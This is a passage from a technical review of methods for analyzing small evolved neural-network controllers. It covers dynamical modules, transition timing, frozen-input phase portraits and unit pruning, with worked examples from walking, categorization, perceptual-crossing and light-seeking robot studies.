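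The analyst first runs the circuit and looks for quasistable states, which appear as plateaus in the outputs. This circuit has four, and it moves from one to the next as neuron 1 turns on, neuron 2 turns on, neuron 1 turns off, and neuron 2 turns off. The cycle then repeats.

Next, the analyst lists which neurons move in each transition. Here only one neuron moves in each, so every module is one-dimensional. A network of N neurons has 2ᴺ − 1 possible sets of moving neurons, which is 7 for three neurons and 31 for five. If all the neurons move at once, the method doesn't simplify the analysis.

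The analyst then holds the remaining neurons constant and studies the smaller system. With neuron 2 held constant, neuron 1 behaves like the single neuron in the first section, which is bistable only for constant inputs within 0.415 of the middle of its range. When neuron 2 is on, neuron 1's input is about 1 below the middle, so it has only a low resting state. When neuron 2 is off, the input is about 1 above the middle, and neuron 1 has only a high resting state. Each time neuron 2 switches, it removes the state that neuron 1 was resting in. Neuron 1 does the same to neuron 2, which keeps the cycle going.

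The same reasoning gives the minimum strength of the connections. With cross-weights of size w, and biases adjusted to keep each neuron centered, each neuron shifts the other's input by w/2 in either direction. For the rhythm to continue, w/2 must exceed 0.415, so w must exceed 0.83. The full network comes to rest if w is below about 0.92. This limit is higher because a neuron that is on has an output closer to 0.95 than to 1.

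### How long a transition takes

The simplest timing calculation applies to a neuron whose target stays fixed until it reaches its threshold. Let A be the target, y₀ the starting state and y_c the threshold. The state approaches the target exponentially, as in the step network, and solving that formula for the moment when y = y_c gives

t = τ ln((A − y₀)/(A − y_c))

A neuron that starts at y₀ = 0 and has its threshold at y_c = 4 reaches the threshold at t = τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, if its target is 8. If its target is 4.4, it takes τ ln 11, or about 2.40τ. The table shows how much these times change if the true target is 0.1 lower than the analyst thinks.

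| Target A | Time to threshold | Time if A is 0.1 lower | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.69τ | 0.71τ | 2% |
| 6 | 1.10τ | 1.13τ | 3% |
| 5 | 1.61τ | 1.69τ | 5% |
| 4.4 | 2.40τ | 2.66τ | 11% |
| 4.1 | 3.71τ | never reaches it | – |

The predicted time is more sensitive to the target A when A lies just past the threshold, because the neuron slows down as it approaches its target. For y₀ = 0, a small decrease in A lengthens the time by about τy_c/(A(A − y_c)) per unit of A. This is 0.125τ at A = 8 and 2.27τ at A = 4.4, so the second prediction is about 18 times as sensitive.

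Small errors in the constants can therefore have large effects. In the previous section's example, counting a nearly saturated neuron as fully on overstated an input by 0.4. The same error here makes the estimated target 0.4 too high. If the estimate is 8, the true target is 7.6 and the transition takes 0.75τ instead of 0.69τ. With an estimate of 4.4, the true target is 4.0, exactly at the threshold, so the neuron never crosses it.

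The inputs may also drift while the neuron is on its way. Suppose that the neuron driving the transition is still switching on, so the target starts 2 units below its final value and closes that gap exponentially with the same time constant τ. The solution for y₀ = 0 is

y(t) = A − (A + 2t/τ) e^(−t/τ)

With a final target of 8, the neuron now reaches its threshold after 0.90τ instead of 0.69τ. With a final target of 4.4, it takes 3.32τ instead of 2.40τ.

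The assumption of constant inputs is more accurate during slow transitions, because the other neurons have longer to settle. But any remaining error has its largest effect on timing in these transitions.

### Predicted and actual phases

In the two-neuron circuit, each neuron excites itself, so its target changes with its own output and the formula does not apply directly. The analyst can still hold the other neuron constant and integrate a single equation. Suppose neuron 1 is resting in its high state when neuron 2 switches on and stays at an output of exactly 1. Neuron 1 then takes 4.5 time units to fall to its threshold. The other three phases have the same length by symmetry, so the predicted cycle lasts about 18 time units.

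Integrating both equations together gives about 5.5 time units per phase and 22 per cycle, so the module analysis predicts the right order of events but makes the cycle about 18% too short. Most of this error comes from overlap between the transitions. After neuron 2 crosses its threshold, its output takes about two more time units to reach 0.9, and neuron 1 has already begun to fall by then. Replacing the idealized outputs of 0 and 1 with the most extreme values the neurons reach, 0.04 and 0.96, raises the prediction only to 4.6 time units per phase.

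The method can't be used if the neurons never saturate. In the previous section's version of the oscillator, with self-weights of 4.5 and cross-weights of 1 and −1, neither output can stay above 0.92 or below 0.08. Each neuron is bistable only for inputs within about 0.06 of the middle of its range, and the other neuron can push its input as much as 0.5 away from the middle. The states go around the cycle without long pauses, so the analyst can't reasonably treat either neuron as constant during any part of it.

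### Parameter changes that cancel out

The companion paper also found that some coordinated changes to the parameters of its evolved circuit left the overall dynamics essentially unchanged. The definition of a module suggests how such changes can arise.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 of a three-neuron circuit belong to one module and always switch together. They excite neuron 3 with weights of 5 and 1, so its input is 6 when they are on and 0 when they are off. Changing the weights to 3 and 3 gives the same two inputs. The change affects neuron 3's input only during a switch, and only if one neuron leads the other. Comparing the two circuits connection by connection would show a large difference, although they behave almost identically.

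In the timing formula, adding the same amount to A, y₀ and y_c also leaves the time unchanged. In the network, this corresponds to strengthening the connection from a neuron that stays on throughout the cycle and lowering the receiving neuron's bias by the same amount. A change in the time constant can also make up for a change in the target. For example, a neuron with a target of 4.4 and τ = 0.29 reaches its threshold after 0.69 time units, the same as a neuron with a target of 8 and τ = 1.

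A test of timing would not distinguish the neurons in this last pair, but they would respond very differently to a disturbance. If new inhibition lowers both targets by 0.5, the neuron with the target of 8 takes 10% longer to reach its threshold, while the other never reaches it. So two circuits can have the same rhythm and the same modules but differ in how close they are to losing that rhythm.

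### Three populations of evolved walkers

Because a single circuit might not be representative, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher evolved one population each of three-, four- and five-neuron walking CPGs and analyzed the ten best of each size. They could decompose all 30 into dynamical modules.

The modules were multistable, meaning that other neurons could switch them between several stable output patterns. The researchers could explain each rhythm as a closed chain in which one module destabilizes the next until the activity returns to where it began, as in the two-neuron example. They also enumerated the modular structures possible in principle. One-dimensional modules were frequent, and some had an identifiable function.

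In many circuits the modules changed during the cycle, so a neuron could switch with one group in one phase and with a different group in another. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher called these "dynamic dynamical modules". The analyst has to repeat the grouping for every transition and cannot draw a single diagram of the circuit's parts.

The analyst also cannot identify the modules from the wiring, because they are defined by when neurons switch. The circuits varied a great deal in their connections and neural parameters but still followed the same general principles. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher explained this by degeneracy, in which many different causes lead to the same result. Many sets of parameters produce similar dynamics, many kinds of dynamics produce similar behavior, and different behaviors can earn similar fitness. *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory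 network* describes a similar separation between wiring and function in biology. Its gene network consists of dynamical modules that each drive a different aspect of the whole network's behavior, although the network's structure is not modular. These modules share the same regulatory structure but differ in their components and in their sensitivity to regulatory interactions.

The 30 successful decompositions are good evidence that the method works on small, high-performing CPGs. They are weaker evidence that it works on larger networks or on poor walkers, which may have less clear-cut rhythms. Performance increased with the number of interneurons (neurons that connect other neurons and do not drive the leg), so there is a reason to evolve larger circuits. But Beer, Chiel and Gallagher concluded that, without other constraints, there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to remain functionally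 decomposable as interneurons are added. Evolution selects for walking, and a circuit in which many neurons change at once may walk as well as one in which they change one at a time.

A later paper, *Qualitative Functional Decomposition Analysis of Evolved Neuromorphic Flight Controllers* (Boddhu and Gallagher, 2012), uses a looser kind of decomposition. Boddhu and Gallagher evolved CTRNN-based controllers for a flapping-wing robot, then used a technique based on frequency grouping to divide them into functional blocks that they could explain. This qualitative analysis can help show what the parts of a controller do, but it does not provide the kind of timing predictions that dynamical modules were designed to give.

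### When the leg sets the timing

A CPG's inputs from other neurons may be nearly constant throughout a phase, but the signals from a moving leg keep changing. Gallagher and Beer found that in the one-legged walker from the first section, the two motor neurons that swing the leg form a circuit with two stable resting states, one at each end of a multistable range. As the leg swings, feedback from the leg-angle sensors moves the circuit through this range until the current state disappears and the circuit switches to the other. The switch reverses the swing, which eventually moves the feedback back the other way.

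The two motor neurons resemble a dynamical module, except that the signal that switches them changes gradually and depends on their own earlier effect on the leg. Holding the leg angle constant would stop the rhythm, but the analyst could still find which states the pair can rest in at each angle. This applies the same method to a signal from outside the network. It would not give the time between switches, which depends on how fast the leg moves.

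The body affects how long each phase of the walk lasts. When the agent is waiting with its foot up, the leg swings back and forth symmetrically. When the agent walks, the foot-down and foot-up phases differ in length, because the motor neurons must move the whole body when the foot is down but only the leg when it is up. A formula that contains only weights, biases and time constants cannot predict this difference. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher likewise found that they had to analyze the mechanics of the model body to relate neural activity to behavior.

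Other parts of the walker work more like the chains of switching found in the CPGs. While the agent waits, an interneuron on each side inhibits the foot neuron, whose activity oscillates below the level needed to put the foot down. When an object crosses one of the working proximity sensors, the sensor's neuron shuts off the interneuron on its side. This releases the foot neuron, so the foot goes down and the leg pushes the agent along. The foot neuron then excites the interneuron, which turns back on and ends the step.

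This chain also depends on the leg's rhythm. The interneuron's activity is locked to the swing, so the sensor can shut the interneuron off only while the leg is swinging towards the object, which is why the step takes the agent towards the object. An analyst who treated the swing neurons as constants while studying the foot neuron and the interneuron could explain how a step starts and ends, but not why it goes in that direction.

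## Freezing sensory input to map a network's momentary dynamics

Most signals that reach a moving agent keep changing, as a leg angle does while the leg swings. An analyst can still work out where the network's state would go if those signals were frozen at their current values. The resulting map is called an instantaneous phase portrait. All the neurons remain free to vary, whereas a dynamical module includes only a few at a time.

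### Building a series of portraits

To make a portrait, the analyst runs the agent normally, records its sensor readings and neural states, and picks one moment. The analyst then puts the sensor readings from that moment into the network's equation as constants, starts the network from many different states, and lets it settle. This reveals the network's attractors and their basins of attraction, the sets of starting states that lead to each one. The analyst has to find unstable equilibria, which often lie on the boundaries between basins, by solving the equation directly, because a simulation moves away from them. Finally, the analyst calculates the direction and speed of change at a range of other states.

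The analyst repeats this for successive moments, producing a series of phase portraits. The attractors usually shift only slightly from one portrait to the next, but at a bifurcation one appears or disappears. Plotting the recorded neural states on these portraits shows which basin of attraction the network was in at each moment, which attractor it was moving toward, and how far it was from that attractor.

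The table of the example neuron's stable states in the first section amounts to three such portraits. They correctly predict that an input of +0.5 lasting 50 time units switches the neuron on permanently.

Sometimes there is no obvious value at which to freeze an input. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) studies networks trained to navigate, which receive a signal about the agent's latest action. The agent never stays in the same place, so the researchers froze this signal at the average of the four possible actions. This lets the network settle, but the average does not match any move the agent actually makes. The researchers also point out that a trained network runs only for a finite time, so an analyst should expect "slow points", where the state almost stops changing, rather than exact equilibria.

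### The network alone and the whole loop

Freezing the input separates the network from everything else that shapes its behavior. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, describe an agent and its surroundings with a set of coupled equations. In a simplified form, with y for the neural states, s for the sensor readings, p for the body's position and e for the surroundings, they are:

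dy/dt = F(y, s)

s = S(e, p)

dp/dt = B(y, p)

de/dt = E(e, p)

The neural states move the body, the body's position affects the sensor readings, and the readings change the neural states. An instantaneous phase portrait keeps only the first equation and treats s as constant.

Buhrmann and colleagues also cut the loop on the motor side, letting the motor commands vary freely and studying how the sensor readings respond. They call this relation the sensorimotor environment, and it is the same for all agents with the same body and surroundings, whatever their networks do. It complements the portraits, which show how a network responds to each reading but not which readings its movements will produce. The analyst has to close the loop again to find the paths an agent can follow.

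Closing the loop can produce behavior that none of the portraits contain. Suppose the example neuron moves an agent in such a way that its own input I falls when its output o is above one half and rises when o is below one half:

dI/dt = 0.1(½ − o)

With frozen input, a single neuron cannot oscillate, so every portrait contains only resting states. The coupled system has only one equilibrium, at y = 3 and I = 0, which is unstable (its eigenvalues are 0.06 and 0.44). The system therefore approaches a repeating cycle, for the same reason as the two-neuron oscillator in the second section.

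The portraits still help explain this cycle. The input climbs until the off state vanishes and the neuron switches on, then falls until the on state vanishes and the neuron switches off. The swing neurons in Gallagher and Beer's walker behave in much the same way. But the portraits don't show the rate of 0.1, which strongly affects how long the cycle lasts.

### The agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

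Beer (2003) combined both kinds of analysis in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. The agent, which has a circular body, moves left or right as a single object falls towards it. It has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It senses the object with seven rays spread over 30 degrees, and each ray that meets the object gives a stronger signal the closer the object is. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The difference between the two motor outputs sets the agent's velocity. The best agent centers itself under the object, scans it by moving back and forth, and then stays underneath or moves away.

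Beer analyzed this agent at three levels. At the first, he treated the network, body and object as one system, whose variables are the 14 neural states, the object's height and its horizontal offset from the agent. Because the object is part of the system, there is no external input. Sixteen dimensions can't be plotted directly, so Beer looked for informative projections. One shows only the height, the offset and the output of one interneuron. Catches end at an offset near zero and avoidances end far from it, so the plot shows where the paths for the two outcomes separate.

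At the second level, Beer froze the network's input by holding an object at a fixed position relative to the agent, and calculated the horizontal velocity at which the network would settle. He repeated this for many positions to make one map of velocities for circles and another for diamonds. He then laid the agent's actual path over the map to see whether the network tended to move the agent towards the object or away from it at each point. In some positions the network has more than one stable velocity, and its response depends on its state when it arrives there. At the third level, Beer traced these responses to the properties of individual neurons and connections.

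The maps give the agent's response to an object that stays where it is, but a falling object passes through many positions, some of which may favor catching and others avoiding. The maps alone therefore don't show when the agent commits to one or the other. To find out, Beer kept the agent running and swapped one shape for the other partway through the fall. If the agent responded to the new shape, it had not yet committed to the old one. By this test, the agent commits only shortly before it has to act.

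The maps also don't show how the network gets from one velocity to the next. The agent and the object move to a new position while the network is still approaching the velocity for the old one. This lag affects how far the agent overshoots as it scans, and so what it senses next. Explaining the scanning movements requires the neurons' time constants as well as the maps.

Beer concluded that the evolved network, taken by itself, "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". In his view, the distinction arises over time, as the network interacts with its body and surroundings.

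In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on Beer's paper, Clark (2004) praised the analysis but found its criterion for a decision odd. It counts a decision as made only when the agent can no longer reverse it, but people often make firm decisions and later change their minds, even without new information. Clark also worries, more broadly, that treating neural, bodily and environmental variables alike may hide important differences between them. He imagines a child playing a video game version of the task, who makes a wrong move and immediately knows it. Explaining this seems to require something in the child that registers the right answer separately from the movement. Beer's agent uses the same few neurons for judging and acting, so it cannot make this kind of mistake. Clark suspects that in an agent that does know circles from diamonds, researchers would find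 inner states that code for one or the other.

Clark's first objection is mainly about the word "decision". Beer measured the point after which the object's shape no longer matters, which is a real property of the agent whatever it is called. The frozen maps also come close to capturing the revisable kind of decision that Clark has in mind. They show the response the network would settle on if nothing else changed, and this response can switch several times before the agent commits to one. The second objection is harder to answer with this agent, because its movements are the only sign of its judgment. Fitzpatrick looked for circle and diamond detectors by intervening on a re-evolved version of the agent. Beer published a response alongside the commentaries and has also given a talk on when an internal state of such a system should count as a representation.

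Zednik (2011) argues that Beer's analysis resembles a mechanistic explanation, even though it uses the mathematics of dynamical systems, which many philosophers associate with general laws. The second level of the analysis fits the mechanistic description well, since Beer separates the agent from its surroundings and examines what each contributes.

### A pulse that ends too soon

The example neuron shows how a correct portrait can lead to a wrong prediction. The neuron is resting in its off state, at y = 0.424, when it receives an input of 1. The frozen portrait for this input has a single attractor, an on state at y = 6.88, and every starting state leads to it. An analyst who looks only at the portrait would predict that the neuron will switch on.

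Whether the neuron ends up in the on state depends on how long the input lasts. As with the input of +0.5 in the first section, it falls back to off unless its state has passed y = 3 when the input ends. Reaching y = 3 takes 3.6 time constants, the integral of dy/(1 − y + 6σ(y − 3)) from 0.424 to 3. A pulse of 3 time units raises the state only to 2.46, and the neuron falls back to off. A pulse of 4 units raises it to about 3.4, and the neuron continues to the on state after the pulse ends.

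The table gives the shortest effective pulse for four input strengths. In all four frozen portraits, the on state is the only attractor.

| Input during the pulse | Shortest pulse that switches the neuron on | Input × duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

The effect of a strong pulse depends mainly on the product of its strength and duration. The required product approaches 2.58, the distance from the off state to the unstable state, because a strong input moves the neuron that far before the leak and the self-excitation have much effect. Weak pulses need a larger product because the neuron slows down near its former off state.

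The outcome also depends on what happened before the pulse. A single pulse of strength 1 and length 3 does not switch the neuron on, but two do if the gap between them is less than about four time units. With a gap of one unit, the state falls only from 2.46 to 2.16 before the second pulse arrives, and it passes 3 about one unit later. With a long gap, the second pulse starts from the off state and also fails. The two cases have the same sensor readings and portraits and differ only in timing.

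### How slowly the input has to change

Phase portraits computed with frozen input predict a network's behavior when the network settles faster than its input changes. Some analysts call this assumption the quasistatic approximation. They can check it by comparing how long the input takes to change with the network's settling time, defined here as the time a small deviation from an attractor takes to shrink to 37% of its original size.

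A neuron can take much longer to settle than its time constant. The example neuron, whose time constant is 1, settles into its off state in 1.65 time units at an input of 0, 2.2 at an input of 0.2, and 7.6 at an input of 0.4. As the input approaches 0.415, where the off state disappears, the settling time grows without limit. The condition is therefore hardest to meet near a bifurcation, where the portraits change most.

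This also affects how closely the neuron follows a moving attractor. If the input rises steadily at a low rate r, the neuron's state lags behind its attractor by about r times the square of the settling time. The lag is about 2.7r at an input of 0 and 58r at an input of 0.4, which is 21 times as large. The input may therefore change slowly enough for the state to stay near the attractor in one part of a behavior, but far too fast in another. In a larger network, the slowest direction of settling limits how fast the input can change, so one neuron with a long time constant can prevent the network from following its attractor closely.

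If the portraits contain more than one attractor, they are not enough to determine the network's state, even when the input changes very slowly. The analyst also needs to know which basin the network was in beforehand. If there is only one attractor for every input, a network that stays close to it as the input changes has no memory, because its state depends only on the current input. Therefore, if a network with one attractor per portrait performs a task that requires internal memory, it must be using states that are still approaching the attractor.

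### Two behaviors with a single attractor

Buckley, Fine and colleagues (2008) evolved controllers of this kind in *Monostable controllers for adaptive behaviour*. Their simulated agent has to approach a series of lights using a single light sensor, which occasionally and without warning moves between the front and back of its body. The agent cannot reverse, so it needs a different way of steering for each sensor position. To test whether the agent could manage without memory, the researchers first tried feed-forward networks without internal state. In 70 evolutionary runs, none got beyond the first stage of training, in which the sensor always stayed at the front.

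Of 50 runs with ordinary four-neuron recurrent networks, three succeeded. All three networks had two stable states without input. When Buckley and colleagues cut off the sensor in the middle of a run, each network settled into one of these states if the sensor was at the front and the other if it was at the back. In these networks, the attractors do correspond to the two ways of steering, as an analyst would expect.

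The researchers repeated the 50 runs with a constraint that favored networks with one attractor. They set all the biases to zero, which guarantees an equilibrium at the zero state, and rejected any network in which that equilibrium was unstable. The constraint does not rule out other attractors, so they also tested the two successful networks. Each settled into the same state from every starting point, and that state remained stable under constant inputs across the range the agent experienced. Both agents still steered in two different ways.

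In these networks, the neural states follow two separate bundles of paths within one basin. When the sensor moves, the old way of steering no longer brings the agent closer to the light, and the unusual signals that result push the network from one bundle to the other. The new way of steering then produces signals that keep it there. The networks may also retain a fading trace of the past, because their time constants could evolve to be as long as 148 time units, while each light lasted only 40 to 60. Either way, the portraits would show one attractor throughout and would not reveal the two behaviors.

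Results from the ten-neuron networks in the same study suggest that this is common. The following counts come from the percentages Buckley and colleagues report for 50 runs of each type.

| Type of ten-neuron network | Successful runs | Stayed in one basin while behaving | Of these, had only one attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 14 | 7 | 3 |
| Zero biases | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Zero biases and stability constraint | 30 | 27 | 24 |

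Half of the successful unconstrained networks stayed in a single basin, although four of those seven had at least one other attractor. An analyst who listed their attractors might therefore assign roles to some that the agent never used. The constrained networks succeeded about twice as often as the unconstrained ones, so relying on a single attractor does not seem to hurt performance in this task. Buckley and colleagues suggest that other tasks might be "attractor hungry". A bistable network can keep information indefinitely, but one with a single attractor depends on its surroundings to renew the information before it fades.

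*Multifunctionality in embodied agents* (Candadai and Izquierdo, 2018) describes one network that handles two tasks with little in common. The agent has the same basic design as Beer's but only two interneurons. It catches circles and avoids lines with a fitness of 95.8%, and balances a pole with a fitness of 95.4%. It receives no signal indicating which task it is doing. Agents evolved for only one of the tasks did little or no better than random agents on the other, so the two tasks require different responses.

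Candadai and Izquierdo froze the input at the values the agent meets in each task and found exactly one equilibrium in every phase portrait. Some equilibria were at the same place in both tasks, while others appeared in only one. They then followed the network as the agent moved, when the input may change before the network settles. For part of the time, the neural activity while catching a circle was almost identical to the activity while balancing the pole, although the agent was tracking the circle with its outermost ray and the pole was swinging around the third ray and across the next three. Different earlier movements had led to the two situations. An analyst with even a complete record of the interneurons during this phase therefore could not tell which task the agent was doing.

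### Agents that have to find each other

The time-scale condition matters most when the timing of the input carries the information. In the perceptual crossing task, two agents move around a ring and must find each other and stay together. Each can also meet a fixed object and a "shadow", which copies the other agent's movements at a distance but does not respond to contact. All three produce the same kind of sensor signal, so an agent can tell them apart only by how the signal changes as it moves.

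Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo evolved networks of two to four neurons for this task in *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (2023). They replaced the usual on/off sensor with a smooth one so they could freeze its reading at any value from 0 to 1. Of 300 evolutionary runs, 26 produced circuits that remained reliable when tested from 36,000 starting positions.

They analyzed one three-neuron circuit in detail. With the sensor off, the circuit has a single stable state, in which the agent moves steadily in one direction. When the sensor reading reaches 0.12, this state becomes unstable and a repeating cycle replaces it. The cycle ends at about 0.55, and with the sensor fully on there are two stable states. In one of these the agent moves in the opposite direction. The network never comes near the other while the agent is behaving.

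Two agents with this circuit keep crossing back and forth over each other. The recorded paths show that this comes from their interaction, not from the cycle in the portraits. When its sensor comes on, an agent starts to turn around, loses contact as a result, and then turns back. This continues for as long as the other agent responds in the same way. Only eight of the 26 reliable circuits had a cycle in their portraits, and having one did not predict whether a pair would keep crossing.

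The cycle probably matters so little because the network has no time to complete it when the agent moves at normal speed. By the sensor's formula, the reading rises from 0.12 to 0.55 as the distance to an object shrinks from about 1.25 to 0.97. At its usual speed of about 0.4, the agent covers this distance in about 0.7 time units, while the shortest time constant allowed during evolution was 1. The network may stay in this range longer when the agent slows down to turn. Merritt and colleagues conclude that dynamics away from equilibrium are key to how the two agents maintain their interaction.

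In *The Effect of Timescale Dependence on Dyadic Interactions*, Severino, Winkler and Barwich (2025) tested the role of timing directly. They evolved 1,000 three-neuron circuits for the same task and selected 111 highly reliable ones. In their example circuit, switching the sensor on creates two basins, one for each direction of movement. When a shadow passes, the sensor comes on too briefly for the network to reach the new stable state, so the agent resumes its original course, the same failure as in the single-pulse example. Contact with the other agent or a fixed object causes repeated signals. If these last long enough, they move the network into a different region of its state space, where it can distinguish the other agent from the object.

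The researchers then sped up or slowed down one agent's movements and neural activity and left its partner unchanged. On average, the agents they examined tolerated a partner about ten times faster or slower than normal. Beyond that, the unchanged agent responded to a slow partner as if it were a fixed object and to a fast one as if it were a shadow. Its network and frozen portraits were the same in every test, so the change in its behavior came entirely from the timing of its input.

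In the later paper *Social contingency in embodied neural networks relies on co-constructed dynamical mechanisms*, Severino, Winkler and colleagues (2026) analyzed 111 robust circuits and found the same mechanism in all of them. Each network recognizes a particular temporal pattern in the sensor signal, and the interaction is stable only while that pattern is present. The agents nevertheless used four different behavioral strategies, switching between them depending on their own past states and their partner's strategy. Reliance on timing is therefore not peculiar to one circuit, although all the evidence comes from a task in which timing is the only clue.

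### Following the state and the attractor together

When the input changes too fast for the network to reach the attractors in the portraits, analysts can still use the portraits by plotting the network's actual state and the attractor for the current input together over time. In the pulse example, the attractor jumps from 0.42 to 6.88 when the input arrives and back again when it ends. The state moves towards the attractor's current position. The outcome depends on which side of y = 3 the state is on when the pulse ends, so the analyst needs both the attractor from the portrait during the pulse and the boundary from the portrait after it.

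*Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) similarly argues that the analysis of CTRNNs designed to carry out computations has to include the changing input as well as the attractors the network has without input. The stable states of these networks have "excitable" connections, which means that a large enough perturbation moves the network from one state to another. Both states can exist before and after the perturbation, so a list of attractors would not reveal the route between them.

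With more neurons, the analyst also has to choose what to plot. Merritt and colleagues had three neural outputs and a sensor reading. They plotted the difference between the two motor outputs, which determines the agent's movement, against the third neuron's output. They showed the sensor reading by color, so they could draw the attractors for all readings in one plot and overlay the recorded path. The plot links neural states directly to movement, but it doesn't show the individual motor outputs, so states with very different outputs can look alike.

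Buckley and colleagues cut off the input at various points in a run, a quick way to find out which basin the network is in without mapping the basin boundaries. Forbes and Beer start from behavior instead. Their agent has to find food while avoiding a predator, and they combine a description of the trade-offs it faces with recordings of its neural activity as it behaves.

None of these methods replaces an analysis of the coupled system. Two three-neuron agents on a ring have seven variables (six neural states and the distance between the agents), and Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that they looked at only a three-dimensional slice. They could not rule out attractors of the pair as a whole. The steady back-and-forth crossing may well be a repeating cycle of this kind, which neither network has by itself, as in the example of the neuron that changes its own input. The activity would then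 be an attractor of the two agents together, even though it is far from equilibrium in each agent's frozen portraits.

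## Removing units, connections and noise from the network

Phase portraits are hard to read for all but the smallest networks. Many evolved controllers contain units and connections that contribute little or nothing to the behavior an analyst wants to explain, and deleting them before the analysis leaves a smaller network to study.

In 1992, Cliff and colleagues analyzed two evolved controllers this way, C1 and C2, for a simulated robot with two driven wheels, six touch sensors and two light receptors. The robot starts at a random place in a circular arena, usually near the wall, and scores points for the time it spends near the center. The walls are black, and the floor and ceiling are white. C1 and C2 were the best individuals of the two highest-scoring populations after 100 generations.

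Their units are simpler than CTRNN neurons. Every connection has a strength of one and a fixed delay. A unit adds up its excitatory inputs and some random noise, and its output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the total increases. Any inhibitory input sets this output to zero. A unit inhibits others only if its own excitatory input exceeds a threshold.

### Reducing controller C1

C1 has 15 units, and Cliff and colleagues could not tell from its wiring diagram how it works. They first deleted unit 0, which sends no signals anywhere, along with its incoming connections. They suspected that many such parts had served a purpose in earlier generations. They then recorded every unit's activity during a run and dropped the units that were consistently inactive. Because they wanted to explain how the robot steers by sight, they also dropped the pathways that only turn it away from a wall after a collision,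 leaving 11 units.

Some of the remaining units were originally inputs for the touch sensors. Unit 2, for example, belonged to a whisker, but it also received visual signals from another unit and inhibited one of the output units. Cliff and colleagues therefore reclassified such units as interneurons. Deleting all the touch inputs would have removed unit 2, which turned out to be the most important switch in the network.

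The noise inside the units still made it hard to see which ones rose and fell together, so the researchers switched it off. They kept the external noise, such as the randomness in the robot's movements. The robot's performance did not fall significantly, but it took a notably different path, approaching the center in two distinct turns and then spinning on the spot. With these recordings and a redrawn diagram, the researchers could explain each phase.

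| Phase | Unit 2 | Active output units | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approach | on | 11 | tight turn |
| Brief transition | off | 11, 12, 13, 14 | tight turn the other way |
| Second approach | on | 11, 13 | wide turn towards the center |
| Spin | off | 11, 12, 13, 14 | spinning on the spot |

Light keeps unit 2 on, and unit 2 inhibits unit 12. When the robot turns towards the dark wall, the light falls and unit 2 switches off. Unit 12 then switches on and excites units 13 and 14, which turns the robot away from the wall. The light rises again, so unit 2 switches off unit 12, and unit 14 switches off with it. Unit 13 stays on because it excites itself, so the second approach differs from the first. At the center, the dark walls fill more of the receptors' field of view, so unit 2 switches off again and the robot spins.

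During the spin, interactions between units 1, 8, 10 and 11 sometimes switch unit 11 off briefly, and the robot drifts slightly. The light is practically the same throughout a zone around the center, so the robot cannot detect exactly where the center is. Drifting makes it more likely to pass over the center, where the score is highest.

### What the noise was doing

When the noise is restored, unit 13 no longer holds its state reliably. Its activity drifts at random, so the robot may switch between the two kinds of turn several times on its way to the center. Unit 2 still controls the main switch, from approaching to spinning, so the noise-free account is correct about that. But it also predicts an orderly sequence of turns that the original robot often does not follow.

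A unit with two connections to itself shows how such drift can arise. Suppose its ramp starts at zero and has a slope of 0.5, the slope in these networks. The two connections double the unit's output and the ramp halves it, so without noise the unit holds whatever value it has permanently. Noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, as it was during evolution, moves the output by up to 0.05 at each step. Nothing pulls the output back, so the unit gradually loses the value it held. The typical drift is about 0.14 after 25 steps and nearly 0.3 after 100.

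The opposite test is to add noise. When Cliff and colleagues made the noise eight times as strong as during evolution, C1 could still reach the center. Its ability to get there therefore does not depend on a precise noise level, although the path it takes does.

### Controller C2

C2 has 16 units, and its light receptors point 60 degrees to either side of the robot's midline, compared with 6 degrees in C1. The same steps reduced C2 to 12 units. One of these, unit 6, receives the signal from the left receptor. It can affect other units only by inhibiting them, and in the recorded runs its input never reached the threshold for inhibition. Removing it left 11 units, and the robot steered with its right receptor alone.

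Cliff and colleagues then simplified the diagram by replacing some parts with simpler equivalents. Unit 9 only passes a signal from one unit to another, so they treated it as a single connection with a strength of 0.5 and twice the usual delay. This replacement ignores the unit's internal noise and is accurate only while the unit's input stays on the sloping part of its ramp. They also combined two parallel connections from unit 10 to unit 1 into one connection with a strength of 2.

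The final diagram has ten units, and unit 1 is central. When the right receptor gets enough light, unit 1 inhibits unit 15 and the robot makes a tight turn. Away from the center, turning reduces the light reaching the receptor, so the turn soon ends and the robot travels in a straight line with short bursts of turning. Near the center, the receptor still gets enough light to keep the robot turning, so it circles there.

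C1 and C2 evolved from equally random starting populations and behave similarly, but they work on different principles, which a test of performance alone would not reveal.

### When it is safe to delete a unit

A unit with no path to a motor is safe to delete, whatever the inputs or starting state, because its activity cannot affect the body. A reliable way to find all such units is to trace the connections backwards from the motors and delete every unit that the search does not reach. Looking only for units without outputs would miss some, such as two units that excite only each other.

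Deleting a unit because it was inactive is safe only for the trials that the analyst recorded. If a unit is inactive in eight independent trials, it could still be active in up to 31% of such trials, at the 95% confidence level. After 100 inactive trials, the limit is about 3%. These limits apply only to trials under the same conditions. Cliff and colleagues point out that their controllers evolved in a single arena and depend on the ratio of its wall height to its floor diameter. With lower walls, the robot would see more of the white ceiling, and the extra light might raise C2's unit 6 above its threshold.

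In a CTRNN, the analyst can also delete a neuron whose output is constant but not zero by adding its constant contribution to the bias of each neuron it feeds. Nadizar, Medvet and colleagues (2022), in *Merging pruning and neuroevolution*, adjusted biases in this way when they pruned connections whose signals hardly varied.

A small change in score justifies deleting a unit only to the extent that the score captures the behavior being explained. The robot's score in the 1992 study measures distance from the center and ignores energy use. An altered C1 that stopped at the center could score about as well as one that spins, although the spin is part of the behavior that needs explaining. Evolution also used only the lowest of eight test results, so a deletion could make the robot worse in the other seven tests without affecting its score, as long as none of those results became the new lowest.

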